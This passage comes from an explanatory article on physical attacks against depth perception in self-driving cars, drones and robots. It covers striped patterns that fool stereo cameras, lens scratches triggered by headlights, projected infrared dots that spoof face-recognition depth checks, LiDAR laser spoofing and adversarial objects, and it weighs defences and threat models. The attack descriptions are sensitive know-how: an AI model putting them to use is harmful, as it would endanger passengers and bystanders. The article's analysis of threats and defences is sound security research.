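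The effect of the stripes depends on how well the two cameras are aligned. With perfect alignment, both images contain the same stripes, and the model PSMNet tended to place parts of the panel too far away, in places by tens of metres. A drone might mistake such a region for a gap and fly into it. A slight misalignment, which is common in real cameras, makes the stripes differ between the images, and parts of a panel 7 m away then appeared at about 2 m, the shortest distance the model can output. Guo and Tan obtained these results by adding simulated stripes on a 1.6 by 1.8 m panel to recorded images from KITTI, and they leave tests on real stereo cameras and drones to future work. People would not see the flicker, but they would see the panel, which might pass for an illuminated advertisement in a city but would look odd in a field.

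### A scratch that waits for headlights

The *DoubleStar* attack requires somebody to be present with a light. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes SLASH, an attack in which the attacker scratches the camera's lens or protective cover while the vehicle is unattended, and then leaves. The scratch has little effect until a bright, compact light such as a headlight shines on it. The scratch then scatters the light into a streak across the image, close to the vehicle the light came from.

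Most of the tests concern depth estimation from a single camera. These models have no disparity to measure, so they rely on cues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the road, and a streak can directly cause errors. On recordings from nuScenes, a pair of optimised scratches made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. Random scratches shifted the average estimate by less than 8%, so ordinary wear can also distort depth, though less. Models that detect whole vehicles in 3D were less affected, with average shifts below 9%, perhaps because they use learned information about the typical size of a car.

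For the physical tests, the team mounted two cameras one above the other, gave one of them a scratched cover and drove a car towards them. The scratched cover shifted the car's apparent distance by about 4.7 m by day and 7.0 m at night, with the strongest effect when the car was 15 to 30 m away. In one daytime case, a model estimated the car's distance as 20 m through the clean cover and about 26 m through the scratched one. With the car's lights off at night, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by less than 2%, which is convincing evidence that the headlights trigger the attack. The experiment did not measure the car's true distance, so the shifts are differences between the two cameras' estimates. They come from one site and one target vehicle.

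In the only stereo test, the team placed a scratched glass cover over one lens of a RealSense camera and left the other lens clean. In the area of the streak, a surface 21 m away appeared to be about 2 m away. For the example camera above, that would mean a disparity of 42 pixels instead of 4. The clean lens probably does not help because the streak has no true match in its image, so the software pairs the streak with whatever fits best. This was a single demonstration without a success rate.

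The team also measured how the attack's strength relates to the streak's visibility. They measured visibility by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when an altered image is closer to the original. The table shows the night-time results for MonoDepth2, one of the single-camera models.

| Scratches | Shift closer | Image similarity | Shift farther | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
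| 1 | 23.0% | 30.0 dB | 8.5% | 32.6 dB |
| 2 | 29.1% | 27.0 dB | 8.5% | 29.4 dB |
| 3 | 36.1% | 25.7 dB | 9.1% | 27.3 dB |
| 4 | 40.3% | 24.3 dB | 8.8% | 25.9 dB |

Extra scratches make the streak in the image more visible. They also increase the error when the attacker wants a vehicle to seem closer, but add almost none when the attacker wants it to seem farther away. But image similarity measures only how little the data changes, and people near the vehicle see just a worn cover. He, Zhuang and colleagues argue that an inspector would take the scratch for ordinary damage, which is plausible, although they did not ask any inspectors. Even without suspecting an attack, a fleet operator might end it by replacing the scratched cover.

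Like the tape that Laskov describes for LiDARs and cameras, the scratch moves with the vehicle, and the attacker must touch the vehicle to make it. The tests used covers mounted directly in front of the lens. Many cars have cameras behind the windscreen, where the greater distance between glass and lens would change the streak. The team has not tested that arrangement.

### Cameras that project their own light

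A structured-light camera detects the infrared dots it projects, so a printed pattern in ordinary ink should have much less effect on it. An attacker can project competing dots instead. Wu, Cheng and colleagues did this in *DepthFake* (2023) to face-recognition systems that use depth to tell a living face from a printed photograph.

One attack estimates the depth of a person's face from a single ordinary photo and calculates where a depth camera's dots would fall on a face of that shape. An infrared projector then casts dots in that arrangement onto a flat print of the photo. This is possible because most such cameras always project the same pattern, which an attacker can learn from another camera of the same model.

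The dots have to be placed accurately. With the focal length and baseline used above, if a cheek is 50 cm from the camera and the tip of the nose is 2 cm closer, the dots on the nose shift by 7 pixels relative to those on the cheek. A projector can reproduce this because it only has to move spots of light, whereas nobody could bend a sheet of paper precisely enough to make a convincing face.

The team tested three commercial face-recognition systems and one access-control device in a laboratory, using the faces of 50 people. The attack succeeded in 79.4% of cases when the system checked only depth for signs of a living person, and in 59.4% when it also checked the colour image. When the system checked both, the attacker also had to make adversarial changes to the photo and line it up with the dots.

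*DepthFake* shows that an attacker can physically produce fine depth detail that would be hard to build or to preserve in a sparse LiDAR scan. The false relief is only centimetres deep, and the light that creates it is invisible. This is possible because the camera records the face densely from close up and the attacker controls where the photo stands. Neither condition holds when a car approaches an object from 50 m away. The attack is also conspicuous, since a guard would question someone holding up a photograph and a projector at a locked door.

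Wu and colleagues suggest that cameras should randomise their dot patterns. The idea resembles random pulse timing in LiDAR, which stops attackers from placing false points accurately. A random pattern might likewise stop attackers from faking a convincing face, but it might not stop them from flooding the camera with dots, which would be enough to blind a robot.

There is much less evidence on time-of-flight cameras. Wu and colleagues mention them as one of three kinds of camera used for face recognition, but tested only structured light. Attacks seem possible in principle, because a time-of-flight camera that compares the phase of outgoing and returning light cannot separate two waves of the same frequency that reach one pixel. If a surface is 1 m away and false light of equal strength arrives with the delay expected from a surface 2 m away, the camera reads 1.5 m.

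Keeping that reading steady would be difficult. Suppose the false light is much stronger than the true reflection and the camera works at 30 MHz. If the attacker's frequency is off by 1 Hz, the false distance runs through the camera's whole 5 m range every second. If the camera combines several frequencies, the attacker would have to produce a consistent false distance at each one. As with LiDAR, disrupting the measurement should be considerably easier than choosing its value. In the closest measured result, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues used infrared pulses to remove nearly all the points from the RealSense L515, a short-range LiDAR. Phase-measuring cameras may not respond in the same way.

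### When a model uses both colour and depth

Robots often recognise objects from a colour image and a depth image together, a combination known as RGB-D. Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, found that the depth image offers little protection, because an attacker could defeat the combined system by altering the colour image alone. This makes the system easier to attack physically, since printing a pattern is easier than altering an object's shape.

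The researchers looked for the reason inside the neural networks and found that the internal layers differed more from one another in a network trained on colour than in one trained on depth. They conjecture that greater differences go with a more complicated decision rule, which is easier to exploit with small changes. On this account, depth is the more robust input, but a model that combines the two inherits the weakness of colour.

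With a stereo camera, a flat, repeating pattern can change both the colour image and the measured depth. A system that treats the two as independent evidence would then be overconfident. Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues did not test patches that alter depth, because they assumed that an attacker would have to assemble physical objects to do so. That assumption is often roughly true for LiDAR, but it is wrong for stereo cameras.

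The practical effect depends on how the model uses depth. The recogniser converts distances into the direction each surface faces before using them. If a striped panel at 10 m appears at 6 m, every point moves along its ray in the same proportion, so the panel looks smaller but faces the same way. The recogniser might hardly react, while obstacle-avoidance software would react strongly. A pattern that displaced only part of the panel would create a false edge and could affect both.

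### How robots differ from cars

A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to brake, but a warehouse robot moving at 1 m/s and slowing by 1 m/s each second stops within 50 cm. The robot can therefore rely on measurements from much closer range, where a given mismatch causes a much smaller depth error. With the example camera, a 4-pixel mismatch changes the measured distance to an object 1 m away by only about 5 cm.

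An error of 5 cm hardly matters for a robot that only has to avoid a shelf, but it may cause an arm to knock over a cup instead of picking it up. Errors from repeating patterns do not shrink in proportion at close range. A rack 1 m away with bars 8 cm apart could appear to be 60 cm or 3 m away. However, the robot has a better chance of telling the bars apart at 1 m, because they are 56 pixels apart in the image and a label or a chip in the paint may distinguish one from the next.

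Low speed also gives the robot more time. It takes 3.5 seconds to cross the range from 4 m to 50 cm, in which structured-light cameras work well, and captures about 100 images on the way at 30 a second. An attack that lasts half a second might stop the robot, which is usually a nuisance. To make it hit something, an attacker probably has to falsify the depth in most of those images. A printed pattern or a scratched lens can do this without further effort, while a projected beam has to follow the robot. The risk is greater for drones, because even a sudden stop or sideways movement can be dangerous close to a tree or a building.

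Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* that machines designed to operate alongside people pose significant risks if someone compromises their safety functions. A robot that misjudges the distance to a nearby worker may have less than a metre in which to correct the mistake. How easily an attacker can reach the camera depends on the site. Visitors to a hospital or a shopping centre can walk up to a robot, whereas a stranger in a warehouse stands out. Staff who walk the same corridor every day are also more likely than a passing driver to notice a new striped panel.

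A robot also tends to have fewer sensors against which a false reading could be checked. Zhou and colleagues, and Guo and Tan, note that LiDAR and radar are often too expensive or too large for small drones, which therefore depend on stereo cameras. Adding LiDAR may not solve the problem, since Bhupathiraju and colleagues also attacked a model that combines it with stereo.

For drones, the physical evidence consists largely of the slow, low flights in *DoubleStar*. Kawaoka and colleagues flew drones only in simulation, and Guo and Tan did not simulate flight. The University of Florida's account extends the findings on striped patterns to drones and ground robots, but the driving test it describes used a road vehicle. There is even less evidence for robot arms and indoor robots. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published physical test in which a false reading from a depth camera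 makes an arm miss its object or sends an indoor robot into a wall. There are geometric reasons to expect both failures, but we can't tell from geometry alone how often they would happen or whether touch sensors and bumpers would prevent serious harm.

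## What the trade-off means for threat models and defences

The trade-off between imperceptibility and physical realisability affects only attackers who need both. Someone who has broken into a vehicle's computers can edit LiDAR or depth points without building anything, and someone who doesn't mind being seen can bolt an object of almost any shape to a car roof. Anyone writing a threat model (a description of what an attacker wants, knows, can do and must avoid) should therefore ask whether the attacker has to go unnoticed before limiting the size of the changes the attacker can make.

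### Does the attacker have to go unnoticed?

Much of the early research on defending image classifiers assumed that an attacker's changes must be imperceptible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random example, may change it only by a small distance, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. They looked for a real product or service that somebody would want to attack under these rules, and found no compelling case in which the change had to be imperceptible.

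This table sorts attackers by what they are free to submit to the model. Its last column adds comparable attacks on distance sensors.

| The attacker may submit | Example from 2018 | Comparable attack on a distance sensor |
|---|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found | Shifting recorded points by 1 cm |
| A given input, changed but with its content intact | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Hiding one particular car by loading its roof |
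| Anything that looks unsuspicious | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards watch | A mirror in a construction sign |
| Anything with the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement | Any obstacle solid enough to damage a car |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone | A laser beside an empty road |

Some attackers don't need their attacks to be imperceptible. A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold any mask or printout in front of its depth camera, because nobody else is there to object. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result.

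In many papers, a hypothetical attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the same person could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. That takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. Similarly, a person who wants to stop a driverless car can stand in front of it, whatever LiDAR it carries.

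Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety often helps an attacker, who may be able to deny responsibility or use the attack for longer before somebody discovers it. But an attacker who benefits from subtlety without needing it can switch to a cruder method when the subtle one fails, so a defence that stops only subtle changes does little against them.

### Small changes as a test of the model

A common reply is that small changes are worth studying even if no attacker would use them, because they reveal faults in the model. Gilmer and colleagues agree, writing that errors an adversary finds by optimisation are "still just errors and are worth removing if possible". *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also distinguishes open research questions from practical dangers, and adds that journalists and policymakers often miss the distinction.

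*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer et al., 2019) strengthens the reply by arguing that a classifier's errors under small adversarial changes and under random noise are signs of the same weakness.

A simple case shows the connection. Suppose a LiDAR records 1,000 points on a car, and noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 cm moves each point along its ray. Suppose also that the detector fails whenever the cloud crosses a flat boundary at an L2 distance $d$ from the noise-free cloud. If $\mu$ is the share of noisy scans in which it fails, then

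$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a detector that fails in 1% of noisy scans, $d$ is 4.7 cm. The total length of a typical noise vector is $\sigma\sqrt{1000}$, or 63 cm. Noise is harmless 99% of the time because most of it points in directions that don't matter, while an attacker who knows the right direction needs less than a tenth of that length. Spread evenly, it comes to 1.5 mm per point.

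Nobody could build an object to within 1.5 mm, and the LiDAR couldn't measure a difference that small. The figure is still informative because it expresses the 1% failure rate as a distance. The formula is only a guide, since real boundaries are not flat. But it fits the results of simulating errors in a car's estimated motion, where random errors did much of the damage that optimised ones did.

However, a test that uses only millimetre shifts would not have revealed that an unaltered couch on the roof hid almost a quarter of cars from PIXOR. To find out whether a detector copes with unusual loads, a manufacturer has to test it with them.

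### Who could notice, and do something about it?

An attack on a driverless car needs to be hidden only from people who could stop it or identify the attacker afterwards. Xu and colleagues class an attack as recognisable if the vehicle's user could notice it, and they expect passengers to become alert when drones keep flying in front of the car. But an empty robotaxi driving to a customer has no passengers. Someone in the back seat may have a stop button but no brake pedal, and at 50 km/h the car covers about 70 m in five seconds. In that time the passenger would have to look up, realise that the drones are a threat and press the button.

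Bystanders have even less influence on a moving car. They matter mostly for attacks that stay in place, such as a mirror sheet on the road, because someone may report or remove the sheet before the target car arrives.

Remote staff may be able to view the car's camera feeds, but how much that helps depends on when they look. If they step in only when the car's software sends a request for help, a false obstacle is likely to alert them, because the car stops and cannot continue. They can then see that the road is empty and deal with the problem. A hidden pedestrian triggers no request, because the software detects nothing wrong. Attacks that hide objects are therefore both more dangerous than false obstacles and less likely to alert remote staff in time.

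Even when nobody could have prevented a crash, an attacker who fears prosecution has a reason to avoid leaving traces for investigators, who are the people most likely to examine the point cloud itself. Small changes to the data help with this. An investigator could mistake a 1 cm shift for noise, whereas high-frequency laser pulses leave a conspicuous patch of scatter. An adversarial object may leave a plausible point cloud, but the car's camera has probably recorded the object and perhaps the number plate of the car carrying it.

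### Checking LiDAR against a camera

An attack that no person can see may be easy for software to detect if the vehicle also has a camera, because the software can compare the LiDAR data with the camera image. If a laser injects a false car into the LiDAR data, the image still shows an empty road, and if a laser removes a pedestrian, the image still shows one.

How well the check works depends on what the camera can measure. An ordinary image gives an object's direction accurately but its distance only roughly. The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues introduced in 2022, exploits this. A frustum is the pyramid-shaped region of space behind one box in the image. The attacker adds or moves LiDAR points inside the frustum of a real car, so that the camera appears to confirm a car at the wrong distance.

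Some geometry shows how far the false car can stray. In one common design, described by Khan and colleagues, the software projects the LiDAR's 3D box onto the image and accepts the pair if it overlaps the camera's box by more than a threshold. Take a car directly ahead at distance $z$, seen from no higher than its roof, and suppose the attacker makes it appear farther away, at $z'$. Its projected box shrinks in height and width in proportion to the distance, so

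$$\mathrm{IoU} = \left(\frac{z}{z'}\right)^2.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the software accepts any distance within a factor of 1.41 of the true one. A car 20 m ahead could appear anywhere from 14 m to 28 m away and still match the picture.

Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked against six designs without access to the models' internals. Three of the designs used LiDAR alone, and three combined it with a camera.

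Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, studied an attacker who has compromised one sensor from the inside, for instance through a malicious component or software update. This attacker uses no laser and can read and alter only that sensor's data. To avoid breaking the data format, the attacker may change the distances along the LiDAR's rays but not their directions. An attacker using a laser faces much the same restriction.

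In tests of EagerMOT, a program that tracks objects using both camera and LiDAR, fusion relied heavily on the LiDAR. Random errors of 100 pixels in the camera's boxes made little difference to the tracking, while errors of half a metre in the LiDAR's boxes degraded it badly. Simulated attacks on version 7.0 of the driving software Apollo left the camera images untouched. A false object in the LiDAR data caused emergency braking, and replaying the LiDAR data in reverse order caused the car to drive into a stationary vehicle that was visible to the camera throughout. These case studies show that such a crash is possible, but not how often it would happen.

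### Deceiving both sensors at once

An attacker can also fool the camera and the LiDAR together, so that their outputs agree. A solid object suits this because changing its shape alters both the distances the LiDAR measures and the shading in the camera image. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues present MSF-ADV, which optimises the shape of objects such as traffic cones until a system using both sensors misses them. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases across several objects and fusion methods. In simulated driving with industry-grade software, the car hit the object every time. The team also 3D-printed an object and recorded it with real sensors.

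The object must be solid enough to cause damage, but it can look like something people expect at the roadside. MSF-ADV therefore weakens the idea that fusion forces an attacker to be more conspicuous.

*Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Cascaded Camera-LiDAR 3D Object Detection Models* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) optimises both the shape and the surface pattern of a single object. On KITTI recordings, the object reduced Frustum PointNet's ability to detect cars by nearly 73%. This model first finds objects in the image and then processes the LiDAR points that correspond to each one. If an attack makes the image stage miss a car, the LiDAR stage never processes that car's points. Adding a sensor can therefore create a weakness if each stage depends on the one before.

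Khan and colleagues also describe an attack by Zhu and colleagues in which physical objects interfere with LiDAR, camera and radar simultaneously.

An attacker using light needs two coordinated devices to fool a camera and a LiDAR together. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated an infrared projector that draws a false pedestrian or car for the camera while a second device injects matching LiDAR points. They did this by pasting image patches and point clusters into 400 KITTI scenes, 20 to 40 m ahead of the vehicle. The detector reported the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%).

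This result is weaker evidence about fusion than it seems. The 3D detector was PointPillars, which detected a well-copied car from LiDAR points alone in the 2023 spoofing tests, so the false picture may have contributed little. The pedestrian result is also sensitive to the confidence threshold. Detections counted if their confidence exceeded 0.5, and their median confidence was 0.56, so a threshold of 0.56 would have cut the rate from 83% to a little over 40%.

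Khan and colleagues also used no hardware, but they list the obstacles a real attack would face. Car cameras have filters that block most light above about 700 nm, so a beam invisible to people needs far more power for the camera to detect it. The two false signals have to arrive within roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other, and at 60 km/h a car moves up to 83 cm in that time. The attacker also has to estimate how the camera and the LiDAR are aligned on the vehicle.

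Few studies have examined such attacks. Of the 48 papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed, seven attack fusion and 15 include real-world tests. They found that papers often recommend fusion as a defence against an attack on one sensor without testing whether it would work. They also found no study of attacks that degrade a sensor gradually over months, although a slow change might be much harder to notice than a sudden one.

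### The attacks side by side

The table compares the main families of attack. "Suspicion" means how likely people at the scene are to find something odd. Every rating in that column is a judgement, because so few studies have asked people.

| Attack | Change in the data | Visible to people? | Suspicion | Equipment | Duration | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts of recorded points | Small | No | None | Access to the vehicle's data | As long as access lasts | Recorded data |
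| Specially shaped object on a car | Large | Yes | High | Cheap sheet material, a computer | While attached | Real car and LiDAR, 12 m of motion |
| Ordinary objects, carried or hovering | Large | Yes | Depends on place and pose | Household items or two drones | Seconds to minutes | Real LiDAR, some tests in motion |
| Mirrors | Large | Yes | Depends on place | About $60 for tiles | Hours or more | Self-driving car at low speed |
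| Infrared laser | Large | Device only | Depends on where the device stands | About $13,700, specialists | While it stays on target | Human-driven car at 60 km/h |
| Repeating pattern for stereo cameras | Often large | Yes | Low for stripes, higher for projected light | Print or projector | While in place | Real braking test |
| Scratch on a lens cover | Small until headlights shine on it | Barely | Low | Brief access to the vehicle | Until replacement | Real cameras at one site |
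| Light aimed at camera and LiDAR together | Large but consistent | Devices only | Depends on where the devices stand | Two synchronised devices | While both stay on target | Recorded data |

The attacks with physical evidence make large changes to the data, except for the scratch, which changes little until headlights shine on it. The attack that makes the smallest changes has received the most work on imperceptibility and has the weakest physical evidence. Attacks that make large changes vary widely in how much suspicion they raise, so threat modellers cannot infer suspicion from the size of the change.

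### Rating the feasibility of two attacks

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, offers manufacturers several ways to rate an attack's feasibility. One of them gives points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment an attack requires. More points mean a harder attack, so a total of up to 13 is rated as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low and anything above that as very low.

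The next table applies this method to the flat-faced ornament that Zhu and colleagues attached to a car and to the laser that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used to hide a pedestrian. The point scale comes from the standard, but the ratings are rough judgements based on the experiments.

| Factor | Ornament | Points | Laser | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month, from the published method | 4 | Up to six months to build and adjust | 17 |
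| Expertise | One expert in machine learning | 6 | Several experts, in optics and electronics | 8 |
| Knowledge | A copy of a confidential detector | 7 | Public information about the LiDAR | 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: drive ahead of the target | 1 | Moderate: needs a clear line of sight | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Custom-built | 7 |
| Total | Medium feasibility | 18 | Very low feasibility | 36 |

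Both totals depend on assumptions that could change quickly. If the target uses a publicly available detector, the ornament's knowledge score falls to zero and its total falls to 11, which rates as high feasibility. If somebody sells a finished laser system, the buyer may need a week, moderate skill and specialised equipment that is available to buy. The laser's total then falls from 36 to about 12, which also rates as high feasibility. A manufacturer that rates the laser only once could miss this change.

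Whether an attack looks suspicious affects only one of the five factors, the window of opportunity, which shrinks if people are likely to remove the object or challenge the operator. A suspicious appearance therefore does little to reduce the feasibility of an attack using an ornament that works within seconds of meeting its target. To assess risk, the standard combines feasibility with the harm an attack would do.

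### Training the detector

Adversarial training against small perturbations relies on future attacks also being small. This may be true of a digital attacker who must avoid leaving obvious traces, but the training gives no assurance against a laser that replaces a thousand points or a couch that adds a few hundred.

Such defences have a poor record even within their own rules. Gilmer and colleagues cite work showing that 18 proposed defences for image classifiers were weaker than first reported. They note that an attacker with full access to a model can do everything a less informed attacker can, so if a paper reports that the model resists the full-access attack more successfully, that attack was probably badly designed.

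Training with odd objects addresses a more realistic threat and worked well against most rooftop loads, though less well against the canoe. It depends on the training objects resembling future ones in shape and position, and it can't help if a laser or a mirror has removed the points the detector needs.

### Checking for physical consistency

A real car blocks the LiDAR's rays and leaves a shadow without points. If the sensor is at height $H$ and an object of height $h$ stands at distance $x$, the shadow on flat ground extends behind it for

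$$\frac{xh}{H-h}.$$

A real car 1.5 m tall, standing 10 m from a LiDAR mounted at 2 m, leaves a shadow 30 m long where the sensor gets no returns from the road. An early spoofing attack that injected 200 points left much of the road behind the false car visible.

CARLO, which Sun and colleagues proposed alongside their 2020 attack, exploits this by checking whether rays seem to pass through a detected car and how much of the car's box is empty. It cut that attack's average success rate from around 80% to 5.5%. SVF, a related design that builds the same information into the detector, cut it to about 2.3%. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2021) looks for points in the region where an object's shadow should be.

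All three defences assume that the attacker can inject only a sparse or incomplete object. According to Duke University, the frustum attack evades all of them. Better lasers weaken the assumption further. A sensor that keeps one return per ray records nothing behind a false point, so an attacker who fills the whole outline of a car also produces its shadow. These checks also cannot reject a solid adversarial object, because it reflects and blocks the laser like any other object.

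These checks are more useful when they target a specific physical impossibility. For example, requiring a car to have points above road level eliminated the false cars caused by mirror sheets.

Hidden objects are harder to find with such checks. Software could treat any region without reliable points as a possible obstacle, so that the car slows down when a laser scrambles part of the scan. This would protect the pedestrian, but it would give the attacker an easy way to stop the car, and wet roads or dark paint might also slow the car when there is no attack.

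### Comparing scans over time

Most driving software follows objects from scan to scan, which filters out brief errors. Suppose it drops an object only after missing it in ten consecutive scans, which take one second at ten scans a second. The jagged ornaments of Zhu and colleagues worked in an average of 59% of scans, and the flat-faced ones in 98%. If each miss were independent, the chance of the software dropping the object in any given second would be 0.5% with the jagged ornaments and 82% with the flat-faced ones. In practice misses come in clusters, so 0.5% is probably too low, but the gap shows why an attack with a moderate success rate per scan can have very little effect on the road.

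A temporal check relies on false data flickering or jumping. The strongest laser and object attacks go long stretches without doing either. An attacker can also design the false data to move plausibly. In experiments by Hallyburton and colleagues, a false object stays still long enough for the software to start tracking it, then accelerates smoothly towards the vehicle. Reversed recordings also cause few jumps, since cars mostly travel along gentle curves.

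### Deciding which sensor to believe

Trackers commonly keep a running score for each object, the logarithm of the odds that it is real. Each matching detection raises the score, and each frame in which a sensor should have detected the object but didn't changes it by

$$\log(1-P_D),$$

where $P_D$ is the expected probability of detection. If the camera should find a real car 90% of the time, a frame without one costs 2.3 points. If a good LiDAR match is worth 3 points, a car that exists only in the LiDAR data still gains 0.7 points per frame, and the software soon accepts it.

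Hallyburton and colleagues propose keeping a separate score for each sensor and raising an alarm when the scores diverge. In this example the gap grows by 5.3 points per frame. Their monitor reduced the success rate of attacks that inject a false object to under 20%. It fails against a frustum attack because the camera still detects a real car in the same direction.

Their second defence also estimates distance from the camera image, tracks each sensor's objects separately and compares the tracks. In tests on KITTI and nuScenes, it reduced safety-critical incidents to under 5% across all the attacks they tried. Attackers can also distort the camera's distance estimate, for instance with scratches on the lens cover, but they would have to produce matching errors in both sensors.

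More fundamentally, both defences treat an object as false and discard it when the sensors disagree. If an attacker has removed a real car from the LiDAR data, the defence therefore discards the camera's correct detection too. Keeping every object that either sensor detects would solve this problem, but any false object would then stop the car. Without a third source of evidence, a designer has to choose which mistake is safer, and the answer may differ between a motorway and a car park.

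### Does a missed detection cause a crash?

A detector's failure matters if it lasts through the part of the approach in which the vehicle would have braked. With speed $v$, reaction time $t_r$ and deceleration $a$, the vehicle must react no later than

$$D = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before the obstacle. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², this is 14 m at 40 km/h and 28 m at 60 km/h. The figure for 40 km/h agrees well with the simulated laser attacks on Apollo using LiDARs without pulse coding, where an attack that began 18 m before the obstacle caused a crash and one that began at 10 m was nearly always too late.

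The ornament's simulated success rate of 98% applies at distances between 10 m and 2 m. By the same formula, a car approaching a stationary target faster than about 32 km/h must start braking more than 10 m away to stop in time, so the ornament would have to work from farther away to cause a crash at those speeds.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang et al., 2023) took published attacks that hide stop signs from cameras and tested them in a complete driving system, where an attack succeeded only if the car ran the sign. None of the representative attacks succeeded, partly because the attackers had optimised for sign sizes that don't match what a camera records as a car approaches, and had ignored how the car moves. When the team designed an attack that accounted for both, the rate of violations rose by around 70%. The earlier attacks' failure therefore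 doesn't prove that vehicles are safe.

A later study from the same group, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), tested attacks on commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one system, but overall success rates were much lower than academic results had suggested. The team attributes part of this gap to a feature that keeps a sign's location in memory after the camera stops detecting it. This temporal check would not help against an attack that hides the sign from the beginning, because the system would have no earlier detection to store.

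These two studies concern cameras and signs. For LiDAR and depth cameras, the tests in which software controlled a real vehicle took place at 15 km/h or less, or covered only emergency braking. Nobody has yet published a test at normal road speeds in which such an attack makes a commercial driverless car, with all its sensors running, hit something.

### Malicious use

It is hard to tell from research papers whether anyone has used these attacks to do harm. Khan and colleagues selected peer-reviewed studies, so a crime would not appear among their 48 cases. A company might also record a successful attack as an unexplained sensor fault. The published physical attacks described here are demonstrations by researchers, mostly with their own vehicles or on closed roads.

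People have interfered with driverless cars by simpler means. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters stopped robotaxis by placing bright orange traffic cones on their bonnets, and they wanted people to see the cones.
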